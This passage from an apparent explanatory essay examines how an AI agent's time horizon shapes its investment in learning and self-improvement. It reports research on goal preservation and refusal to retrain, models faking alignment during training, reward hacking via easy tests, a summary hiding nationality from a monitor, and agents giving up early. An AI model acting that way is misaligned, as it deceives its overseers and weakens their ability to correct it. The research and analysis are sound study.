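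If improvements do get harder, the agent makes more of them when the objective is longer, but it still makes them all at the start. In the next table, every improvement takes two hours. The first raises the agent's speed by 50%, and each later one raises it by half the percentage of the one before. The agent makes every improvement that saves more time than it takes.

| Length of task | Number of improvements | Time spent improving | Extra output |
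|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 0 | 0 hours | none |
| 8 hours | 1 | 2 hours | 13% |
| 50 hours | 4 | 8 hours | 88% |
| 1,000 hours | 8 | 16 hours | 134% |

The agent with 1,000 hours spends twice as long improving as the agent with 50 hours, but that is less than 2% of its 1,000 hours. Someone who watched it only in its second week would see no improvement and might wrongly conclude that its objective was short-term.

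New opportunities to learn may turn up later, such as a software library that takes two hours to learn. With 100 hours left, the agent should learn it if it speeds up the work by more than about 2%. With 20 hours left, the speedup must be over 11%, and with four hours left it must more than double the agent's speed. If opportunities of all sizes keep appearing, the agent will take fewer of them as the deadline approaches, and its learning will decline gradually, as a worker's does in Ben-Porath's model.

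### Deadlines that encourage learning

The break-even rule assumes that the agent can already do the task and that more output is always better. Neither assumption holds for an agent that has to translate a letter from a language it can't read. It only needs enough time to learn the language and then translate the letter.

When the target is fixed, a tighter deadline can even give an agent a reason to learn. Suppose an agent has to process 60 files at one file an hour, and can spend two hours on an improvement that raises its speed by 25%.

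- With 70 hours, it finishes without improving.
- With 50 hours, it finishes only if it improves, because it then processes 60 files in the remaining 48 hours.
- With 40 hours, it fails either way.

Cutting the deadline from 70 hours to 50 gives the agent a reason to improve, but cutting it further to 40 removes that reason. This can't happen in Ben-Porath's model, because people in it always want to earn more. If researchers shorten a deadline and an agent learns more, they should check whether the agent was trying to reach a target before concluding that horizons don't affect its learning.

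### Thirty-two paperclips

An agent may still have reason to act after it reaches its target. Bostrom describes an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. It can never be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification, so it may keep acquiring resources to run more tests.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that something is wrong, and each test removes nine-tenths of the remaining risk. The first test raises the chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. The gain never reaches zero, so an agent that gives up nothing by testing has no reason to stop.

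Bostrom's example therefore depends on the agent having no better use for its resources. If it would accept a 0.05-point lower chance of success to save the resources a test uses, it stops after two tests. A deadline would also stop it. If the goal is to have 32 correct paperclips at five o'clock, tests after five are worthless.

Without a deadline or a penalty for continuing, this small task has an unlimited horizon. The agent could even have a reason to develop better sensors or reasoning, since either would make its tests more reliable.

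### Upgrades that might change the agent's goals

In Ben-Porath's model, learning doesn't change what the worker wants. Real people sometimes accept a change in what they want. Bostrom gives the example of people who decide to have a child, knowing that they will come to value the child for its own sake. An agent that retrains itself may risk a much larger change, and Salib thinks this risk would lead most agents to refuse to retrain themselves.

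Salib's argument starts from the fact that training rewards results, but the agent may learn some other goal that happened to produce them. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce during training, so the AI learned to collect every key it could find. When the researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it couldn't use.

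A paperclip-making agent might similarly learn to value bending metal. If it retrains itself on the same reward, the new version may discover that casting paperclips is faster and come to value casting instead. The developers get more paperclips, but the upgrade is a disaster by the old agent's standards. The agent can't simply copy its real goal into the new version, because that goal is spread across billions of numbers it can't interpret. The online essay *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* makes the same argument.

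Salib concludes that, to improve itself safely, an agent would need to recognise the risk, know how to build a better AI, and know how to give that AI the agent's own goals. Salib expects agents to develop these abilities in that order, because almost anyone can understand the risk, few people can improve on the best AI, and nobody has worked out how to give it the right goals. AI progress should therefore stall at about human level if AI agents get to decide whether to improve themselves.

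So far, companies decide whether to pursue recursive self-improvement in AI. Conitzer reports that they are starting to, although many of the people involved are worried. The companies' decisions don't refute Salib's argument about what an agent would choose for itself. Conitzer's own trial doesn't either, because the model it produced was too small and weak to threaten the system that built it.

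The simplest reply to the argument itself is that many improvements, such as faster hardware, better notes or a new tool, don't change an agent's goals. Salib accepts that faster hardware is a fairly low-risk improvement, but objects that the agent might have to build a chip factory to get it, and that a mind running much faster might develop new priorities. The first objection is weak, because an agent could rent more processors.

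A reply to *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* argues that an AI as good at research as the best humans could probably improve itself without changing its values too much, for instance by choosing its own training material. It would start from methods that had already produced an AI with its values, an advantage human researchers lack when they try to give an AI human values.

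Another reply to the essay raises the problem that an agent may expect a rival company's AI to go ahead anyway, in which case it gains little by refusing. Salib suggests that AI agents could cooperate more easily than people, for example by showing each other their code, and that only a few may be capable enough to matter at first.

The agent's goal also affects how much it risks by improving itself. A comment on *Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine FOOM* points out that an AI whose goal was to increase AI capabilities would have much less to preserve, because a more capable successor would probably share that goal. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the general case for self-improvement that Salib started from, but doesn't answer the objection about changed goals.

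Better measurement could reduce the risk. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes an index of how far a system's goals drift over repeated rounds of self-improvement, along with safeguards to stop the drift. The method is meant to keep systems aligned with the goals their developers intended, but an agent could use a similar one to protect its own goals.

### Does the risk grow with the horizon?

Suppose an upgrade has a probability p of changing the agent's goals so completely that its later work has no value by its present standards. The upgrade is then worthwhile if (1 − p)(1 + g)(H − c) is greater than H. The results for the two-hour upgrade that raises speed by 25% are as follows.

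| Risk of changed goals | Shortest task for which the upgrade pays |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 hours |
| 5% | 13 hours |
| 10% | 18 hours |
| 15% | 34 hours |
| 20% or more | none |

With a longer horizon, an agent loses more if an upgrade changes its goals and gains more from working faster, and both grow at about the same rate. If the risk of changed goals is below 20%, a longer horizon still makes the upgrade more attractive, but above 20% the upgrade isn't worthwhile at any horizon. If Salib is right that the risk is high, agents should refuse such upgrades however long their horizon.

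A longer horizon could make an agent less willing to upgrade if the possible harm from upgrading grew faster with the horizon than the gain did. The changed version might, for example, spend decades gathering power and then use it against the original goal. An agent whose goal ends in an hour would lose nothing from this, so it might accept an upgrade that an agent with a longer horizon would refuse.

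A long horizon also leaves time to make an upgrade safer. Suppose 20 hours of tests would reduce the risk from 20% to 1%. The tests and the upgrade together are worth the time if the task is longer than about 115 hours. An agent with 1,000 hours should therefore spend most of its first day on tests, though it might meanwhile look like an agent that had decided not to improve.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that rationality doesn't require agents to protect their goals, because an agent that abandons a goal never fails at a goal it still has. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button. On this view, she makes no mistake by not pressing it. A critic in the paper's LessWrong discussion objects that she makes a mistake on the first day, when she still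 wants a blue wall and makes a choice that will prevent it.

Another commenter there gives an example in which the answer depends on the horizon. An agent can choose between two actions that each produce ten paperclips now, but one of them also changes its goal to making cakes. If the agent cares only about these ten paperclips, it has no reason to prefer either action. If it wants to make as many paperclips as possible over its lifetime, it should choose the action that leaves its goal unchanged. Salib's argument therefore applies only to agents with a long enough horizon.

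### Training agents to be short-sighted

In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns by trial and error from rewards. Training usually strengthens actions that lead to a high total reward over the rest of the task. Myopic optimisation uses only the reward for the current step, which is the same as setting the discount factor to 0.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combined myopic optimisation with approval from an overseer, who rates how useful each step looks for the rest of the task without seeing the step's outcome. They wanted to stop agents from learning to cheat over several steps by taking early actions that bring undeserved reward later, and weren't trying to prevent self-improvement.

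In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but easy to pass, so it earned high reward even though its programs did badly on separate, more thorough tests. The myopically trained version earned less reward in training but wrote better programs.

In another experiment, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, and a monitor failed to notice. The model did not learn to do this with myopic training.

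The experiment closest to an investment decision used a simple simulated world. An agent earned one point for pushing a block into a hole and lost 0.01 points for every step. A camera ended the game when it saw a block go in, but the agent could push one block in front of the camera and then score with both. Like learning, blocking the camera means giving something up now for a benefit later.

Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. The agent didn't block the camera when its horizon was one step, and it became more likely to block it with longer horizons. Nothing else differed, so the horizon caused the change. However, the researchers calculated these agents' best actions directly. The experiment therefore confirms that a longer horizon creates an incentive to block the camera, but not that a language model would respond to that incentive the same way.

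Short-sightedness also had drawbacks. When the overseer's ratings were unreliable, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all. Farquhar and colleagues also expect short-sighted agents to miss excellent strategies that overseers don't understand. They developed the method for future systems that people can no longer supervise reliably, and didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

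An agent trained this way would get no reward for an improvement that helped only in later steps, unless the overseer approved of it. If the overseer thought reading a manual was a good use of the next ten minutes, the agent would learn to read it. The overseer's horizon would then determine how much the agent learned, much as an employer's horizon can determine how much training a worker gets.

The overseer also has to judge the plan rather than its results. When Farquhar and colleagues based the overseer's approval in the loan experiment on the decisions a fixed model went on to make, the agent again learned to hint at nationality.

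### Why short training may not produce short goals

Myopic training removes the reward for planning ahead, but the model may still plan ahead. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models learn to predict one word at a time and can still write coherent paragraphs. If developers also give a model a certain character, it may pursue aims it was never rewarded for pursuing.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that AI systems may learn goals that extend well beyond the tasks they trained on. For example, OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, and it also followed them in French. A model might likewise learn to follow instructions without any time limit, because that goal is simpler to represent than one with a limit. This is an argument by analogy, since following instructions in another language differs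 from caring about a more distant future.

Training might even favour long-term goals over short-term ones. Suppose a model has a goal that its developers don't want. If it considers only the current step, it acts on that goal, earns a low reward, and further training changes the goal. If it looks ahead and knows that it is in training, it can keep the goal by behaving as the developers want until training ends. Ngo and colleagues conclude that an unwanted goal is more likely to survive training if it is long-term. A developer who trains and uses an agent only on one-hour tasks therefore can't be sure that its goals end within the hour.

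## Experiments on AI agents and observations of deployed systems

Two of the experiments below vary how much time an AI agent has, and others follow agents towards a known end or give them a fixed number of tries. None is quite the most direct test of the horizon effect, which would offer an agent the same upgrade with different amounts of time left.

When an agent's behaviour changes near a deadline, the cause can be hard to identify. The agent may have worked out that an investment is no longer worthwhile, training may have left it with a habit of hurrying, or its developer may have told it what to do.

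### A company that closes after 50 days

In *CEO-BENCH*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) changed the horizon directly. A language model runs a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising and server capacity, and can pay for research projects that improve the product after a delay. Its goal is to have as much cash as possible on the last day, so research is worth paying for only if the better product earns back the cost by then.

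In a separate test, the researchers told the models that the company would run for only 50 days. Every model finished with less cash than it started with. But the researchers report only the cash balances for this test, not what the models spent on research or capacity, so the test doesn't establish whether a shorter horizon makes AI agents invest less.

The losses could have come from investing either too much or too little. In the 500-day version, the best run of Claude Fable 5 was down to about $626,000 on day 30 because the model had spent heavily on growth, but it ended with $12.6 million. A model that ignored the shorter horizon and invested this heavily would probably have lost money in a 50-day company, but one that cut its investment could also have lost money if it attracted too few customers to cover its running costs. Comparing what each model spent in its first 50 days under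 the two horizons would distinguish these explanations.

Final cash is a poor measure of how agents respond to a horizon, even in the full simulation. A simple program ended with $15.8 million, more than any of the 16 models, although its fixed rules did not depend on the number of days left.

In the 500-day runs, Claude Opus 4.8 tried many strategies early, then became more passive once it had built up some cash. GPT-5.6 Sol let its customer base run down to zero by day 420. Fable 5 kept revising its plans until late in the run. On day 469 it wrote a program to forecast its cash, in which weekly spending on operations (mostly reliability and customer support) fell from $35,000 to $7,000 over the last five weeks. A shrinking horizon should produce this kind of cut, because keeping a customer happy is worth little once that customer has no more bills to pay.

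However, that is only one plan, from one model's best run. Claude Opus 4.7 switched to saving cash and waiting much earlier than the other two Claude models, although all three had the same number of days, so a model may stop investing for reasons other than the deadline.

### The last days of a simulated market

Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *CEO Arena*, put eight companies run by different AI models in competition for 500 days. The cheapest research project costs $10,000 and typically takes 45 days, while the most expensive costs $75,000 and typically takes 150. Each company's final score counts its cash and the liquidation value of its stock, but not its research or production capacity. The cheapest project is therefore usually wasted if it starts after day 455, and the most expensive if it starts after day 350.

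GPT-6 Astra earned the highest average score. In one fairly typical run, it stopped ordering new stock on day 490, which was sensible because new stock took five to ten days to arrive and unsold items were worth less than a third of their cost. Over the last ten days, the company took in $39,775, spent $5,840, and finished with only 53 unsold items. On average, Astra ended with about $1,090 of stock, compared with about $4,000 for a fixed-rule program that ignored the time remaining.

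It is less clear that Astra worked this out for itself. The instructions told every model to compare an investment's payback time with the number of days remaining, and warned that research and capacity would be worth nothing at the end. Every run also lasted 500 days, so we don't know what Astra would have done with 200. Stock is also a poor proxy for knowledge. The agents could buy market research, at $1,000 to $25,000 a report, and they kept notes on what had worked. Counting how often they did either as the end approached would come closer to testing investment in learning.

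Agents can also stop preserving a resource for later. In a game from *Same Method, Different Task* (2026), agents drew on a shared resource for eight periods. In the last period, Claude agents took 17.7 units more than their average in the middle of the game, and Llama agents took 9.2 more. When the agents instead had to maintain a reserve that still mattered in the last period, Claude's increase was only 6.0 units and Llama's was 0.6, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

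Leaving some of the resource for later is a kind of investment, and the agents mostly stopped doing it when there was no future to save it for. They may have reasoned that saving was no longer useful, or they may have imitated their training text, in which people often stop cooperating in the last round of a game. The analysis was exploratory, so it needs to be repeated.

In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), AI agents traded with each other for a simulated year, and the odds of a message being misaligned fell by about 10% every 30 days. The researchers had expected misaligned messages to become more common, partly because people tend to stop cooperating as a known end approaches. One possible reason for the fall is that agents tested their trading partners early on and then settled into a routine.

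The agents in these simulations are general language models that read a description of the task. In *Assessing Long-Term Electricity Market Design for Ambitious Decarbonization Targets*, Gonzalez-Ruiz, Rodriguez-Pardo and colleagues (2025) instead trained agents from scratch, by trial and error, to run power companies in a simplified version of the Italian electricity system. The companies avoided investments that would outlast the simulation, so the researchers corrected for this by adding a payment at the end. Because these agents had no text about deadlines to imitate, they are better evidence that a fixed end discourages investment when an agent optimises for profit. They were investing in power plants rather than skills, but the calculation is the same.

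### Language models on the horizon task

Since 2022, researchers have given language models written versions of the horizon task, a slot-machine game in which people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) reports that GPT-3 did as well as people in the short games but showed no sign of directed exploration.

That result depended on the wording. *Exploring the Sensitivity of LLMs' Decision-Making Capabilities* (2023) varied the instructions and the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. After simple changes to the instructions, OpenAI's models of the time balanced exploration and exploitation much as people do. The same model can appear to respond to the horizon under one description of a game but not under another, so any single negative result is weak evidence. *CogBench*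 (2024) later included the task in a standard set of psychological tests for language models.

Another approach is to train a neural network on many such games. In *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the networks received a signal that told them whether each game was long or short. Networks allowed to be more complex made better choices. Ignoring the signal lowers a network's reward, so training favors using it, whereas a chatbot that is told "you have six choices left" may never have learned that the number matters.

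Some models may be too small to explore well at any horizon. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) dropped 8-billion-parameter models from a similar experiment because they explored too little, while a 14-billion-parameter model did about as well as one with 32 billion.

### Exploring with a fixed number of tries

In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave language models a limited number of queries to find the best solution to a hidden problem. In one task, the models looked for the highest point on a curve with many moderate hills and one very high, narrow peak, and each query revealed the height at one point. In another, they explored a tree whose branches held rewards. Some branches gave high rewards at first and then barely improved, while others started low and ended with the highest rewards, rather like the choice between an unskilled job and an apprenticeship. The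 third task was a logic puzzle with hidden conditions.

The researchers also wrote a simple program for each task. The program for the curve task spreads 80% of its queries across the whole range and uses the rest near the best point it has found. The table shows the reward GPT-5 earned as a percentage of the maximum.

| Task | Queries | GPT-5 | Simple program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 36 | 85% | 94% |
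| Curve | 48 | 72% | 97% |
| Tree | 36 | 58% | 94% |
| Tree | 48 | 63% | 96% |
| Tree | 60 | 77% | 97% |
| Logic puzzle | 36 | 68% | 77% |
| Logic puzzle | 48 | 78% | 84% |

These figures come from one example of each task, so the drop on the curve may be due to chance, but tests on 50 examples per task showed the same overall pattern. The models often settled on a mediocre solution early and gained little from extra queries. General ability didn't solve the problem either. Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model than GPT-5, earned 95% on the tree with 60 queries.

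JafariRaviz and colleagues also split the same total number of queries between several independent runs and kept the best solution from any of them. The models did better this way than in a single run, although the researchers proved that an ideal player can't gain from splitting on these tasks. A player who made full use of a long horizon would explore more at the start. The models seem to have committed early however many queries they had, so restarting them helped.

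Models have improved a great deal since GPT-5 was released in 2025. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol, released in September 2026, on finding the best of many options using imprecise measurements. The model used 44% of its measurements on options it had already tested. It lost much more by missing better options (0.93 points) than by choosing badly among those it had measured (0.16 points). But it ran at its lowest reasoning setting and often did no reasoning before answering, so it might explore more at a higher setting.

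The strongest agents can keep exploring for longer when they are allowed more actions. In one test in *ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had 600 actions, instead of the usual 200, to investigate an unfamiliar simulated world. Both kept finding evidence after the 200th action, and Fable continued until the 316th. With the larger budget, Fable found evidence on about a quarter more of what there was to discover.

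This is one of the few tests that lengthen an agent's horizon, but it covers a single puzzle on which these systems had already done comparatively well. An agent with more actions will find more evidence even if it ignores how many it has. To show an effect of the horizon, researchers would have to check whether agents that expected another 400 actions explored more widely in their first 200 than those that did not.

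Some agents stop early even without a deadline. *UltraHorizon* (2025) gave models long exploration tasks and let them decide when to submit an answer. Some submitted too soon and others too late, so the study also included a version with a fixed number of steps. If an agent stopped early when it could have continued for as long as it liked, a short horizon can't be the reason, unless the agent wrongly believed it had one.

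### When an agent runs out of good ideas

The gains from learning can fall over time for reasons unrelated to a deadline. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) followed an AI agent as it tried to improve the design of a neural network. The agent's first six ideas brought very large gains. Most of the next seven, which adjusted the existing design, helped a little, and few of the 29 after that helped at all.

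The agent's gains shrank near the end of the project because it had run out of easy improvements, as a nurse does after twenty years on one ward. Its effort didn't fall, though the gains alone might suggest that it did. It kept proposing small variations and didn't recognize that it needed a different kind of idea until a person widened the range of things it could change. An agent that weighed the likely gains from those variations against the effort of trying them would have given up on them sooner, however long its horizon.

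### Models that think they are running out of room

A language model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can process at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During a long task, an agent's record of what it has read and done gradually fills the window. Users and researchers have noticed that some models hurry or give up when they estimate that the window is nearly full, a behavior called context anxiety.

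*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. Even the hardest versions, which take 4,095 moves, fitted within the models' limits, but models often gave up and said that the answer would be too long. This accounted for 73% of failures for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 66% for DeepSeek R1, but 11% for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

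Giving up is reasonable for a model that can't finish, so the mistake is in the model's belief about its limit. When models showed context anxiety, they overestimated the tokens they needed by about 24%. Otherwise, they underestimated by 19%. However, Igbinedion and colleagues asked for these estimates after the model had answered, so giving up may have affected the estimate as well as resulted from it.

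After the researchers trained a model further on correct solutions that showed no worry about length, its context anxiety fell by more than half, with the same puzzles and token limits as before. This suggests that much of the anxiety is a learned habit, although the extra training may also have given the model a more accurate idea of what it can finish.

Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026), in *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, studied newer models that could free up space in a full context window by using a tool to replace part of their record with a summary. Using the tool takes some work now and leaves more room later, so it is a small investment in the model's ability to continue.

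When a warning appeared that a 64,000-token window was nearly full, Claude Opus 5.5 mostly gave its final answer, while GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly made room in the window and continued. GPT-6.1 Sol read the tool's documentation before using it in 69% of these episodes. Although this is learning with very little room left, the benefit is immediate, so it would be worthwhile under the break-even rule. With a 32,000-token window, GPT-6.1 Sol correctly answered 56% of a set of questions about American government finances when it managed its own record, compared with 21% when the software around it produced the summaries automatically.

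The task continued after the window filled up, so Opus's horizon was not short and it had a reason to invest in making room, as the others did. Its behaviour also depended on one instruction, which told the models to consider summarising only once the window was 85% full. Opus used the summarising tool in just 4% of tasks with that instruction, but when it was removed, Opus summarised regularly and far too early, typically when only 16% of a 128,000-token window was full. Kimi K3 also summarised earlier without the instruction, first doing so at 29% of the same window instead of 84%.

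The window was the same size with and without the instruction, so a calculation about the remaining room can't explain these changes by itself. When Kimi and DeepSeek summarized early with windows of 128,000 tokens or more, they scored about 8 percentage points lower than with automatic summaries.

Kimi K3's developers penalised it in training for taking too long over a task. Devoto and colleagues suggest that this may have taught it to save tokens even when it has plenty, but they haven't tested this explanation. One test would be to tell a model that its context window is larger or smaller than it is. A model that plans around the space it has left should change its behaviour to match what it was told, while one that acts from habit should change much less.

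### Developers have horizons too

Developers decide how much to train a model before they release it, and the payback period matters to them as it does to a firm that trains its staff. Suppose a developer can spend another $10 million on training a smaller model until it answers as well as a larger one, saving a tenth of a cent per answer. At 100 million answers a day, it saves $100,000 a day, and the extra training pays for itself in 100 days. The developer can expect to lose $4 million if it plans to replace the model after 60 days, and to gain $26.5 million if it plans to keep the model in use for a year.

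Daily use matters as much as how long a model stays in use. With twice as many answers a day, the training would break even in 50 days, so heavy use can make up for a model's short life.

The same reasoning applies to sleep-time compute, the work an AI system does before anyone asks a question. Suppose a system can use 50,000 tokens to study a long contract in advance, which saves 8,000 tokens on each question about it. The preparation saves tokens overall only if users ask at least seven questions.

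Developers also influence how much effort a model puts into each task. Chen and colleagues ran Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in their simulated company, using either the researchers' simple software or Claude Code and Codex, the programming tools made by the models' developers. With Claude Code and Codex, the models took far fewer steps per simulated day and ended with less cash. Chen and colleagues suspect that the tools' built-in instructions were the reason. The horizon and the goal were the same in both cases, so someone who saw only the Claude Code or Codex runs could easily have mistaken the effect of the software for the model's unwillingness to invest.
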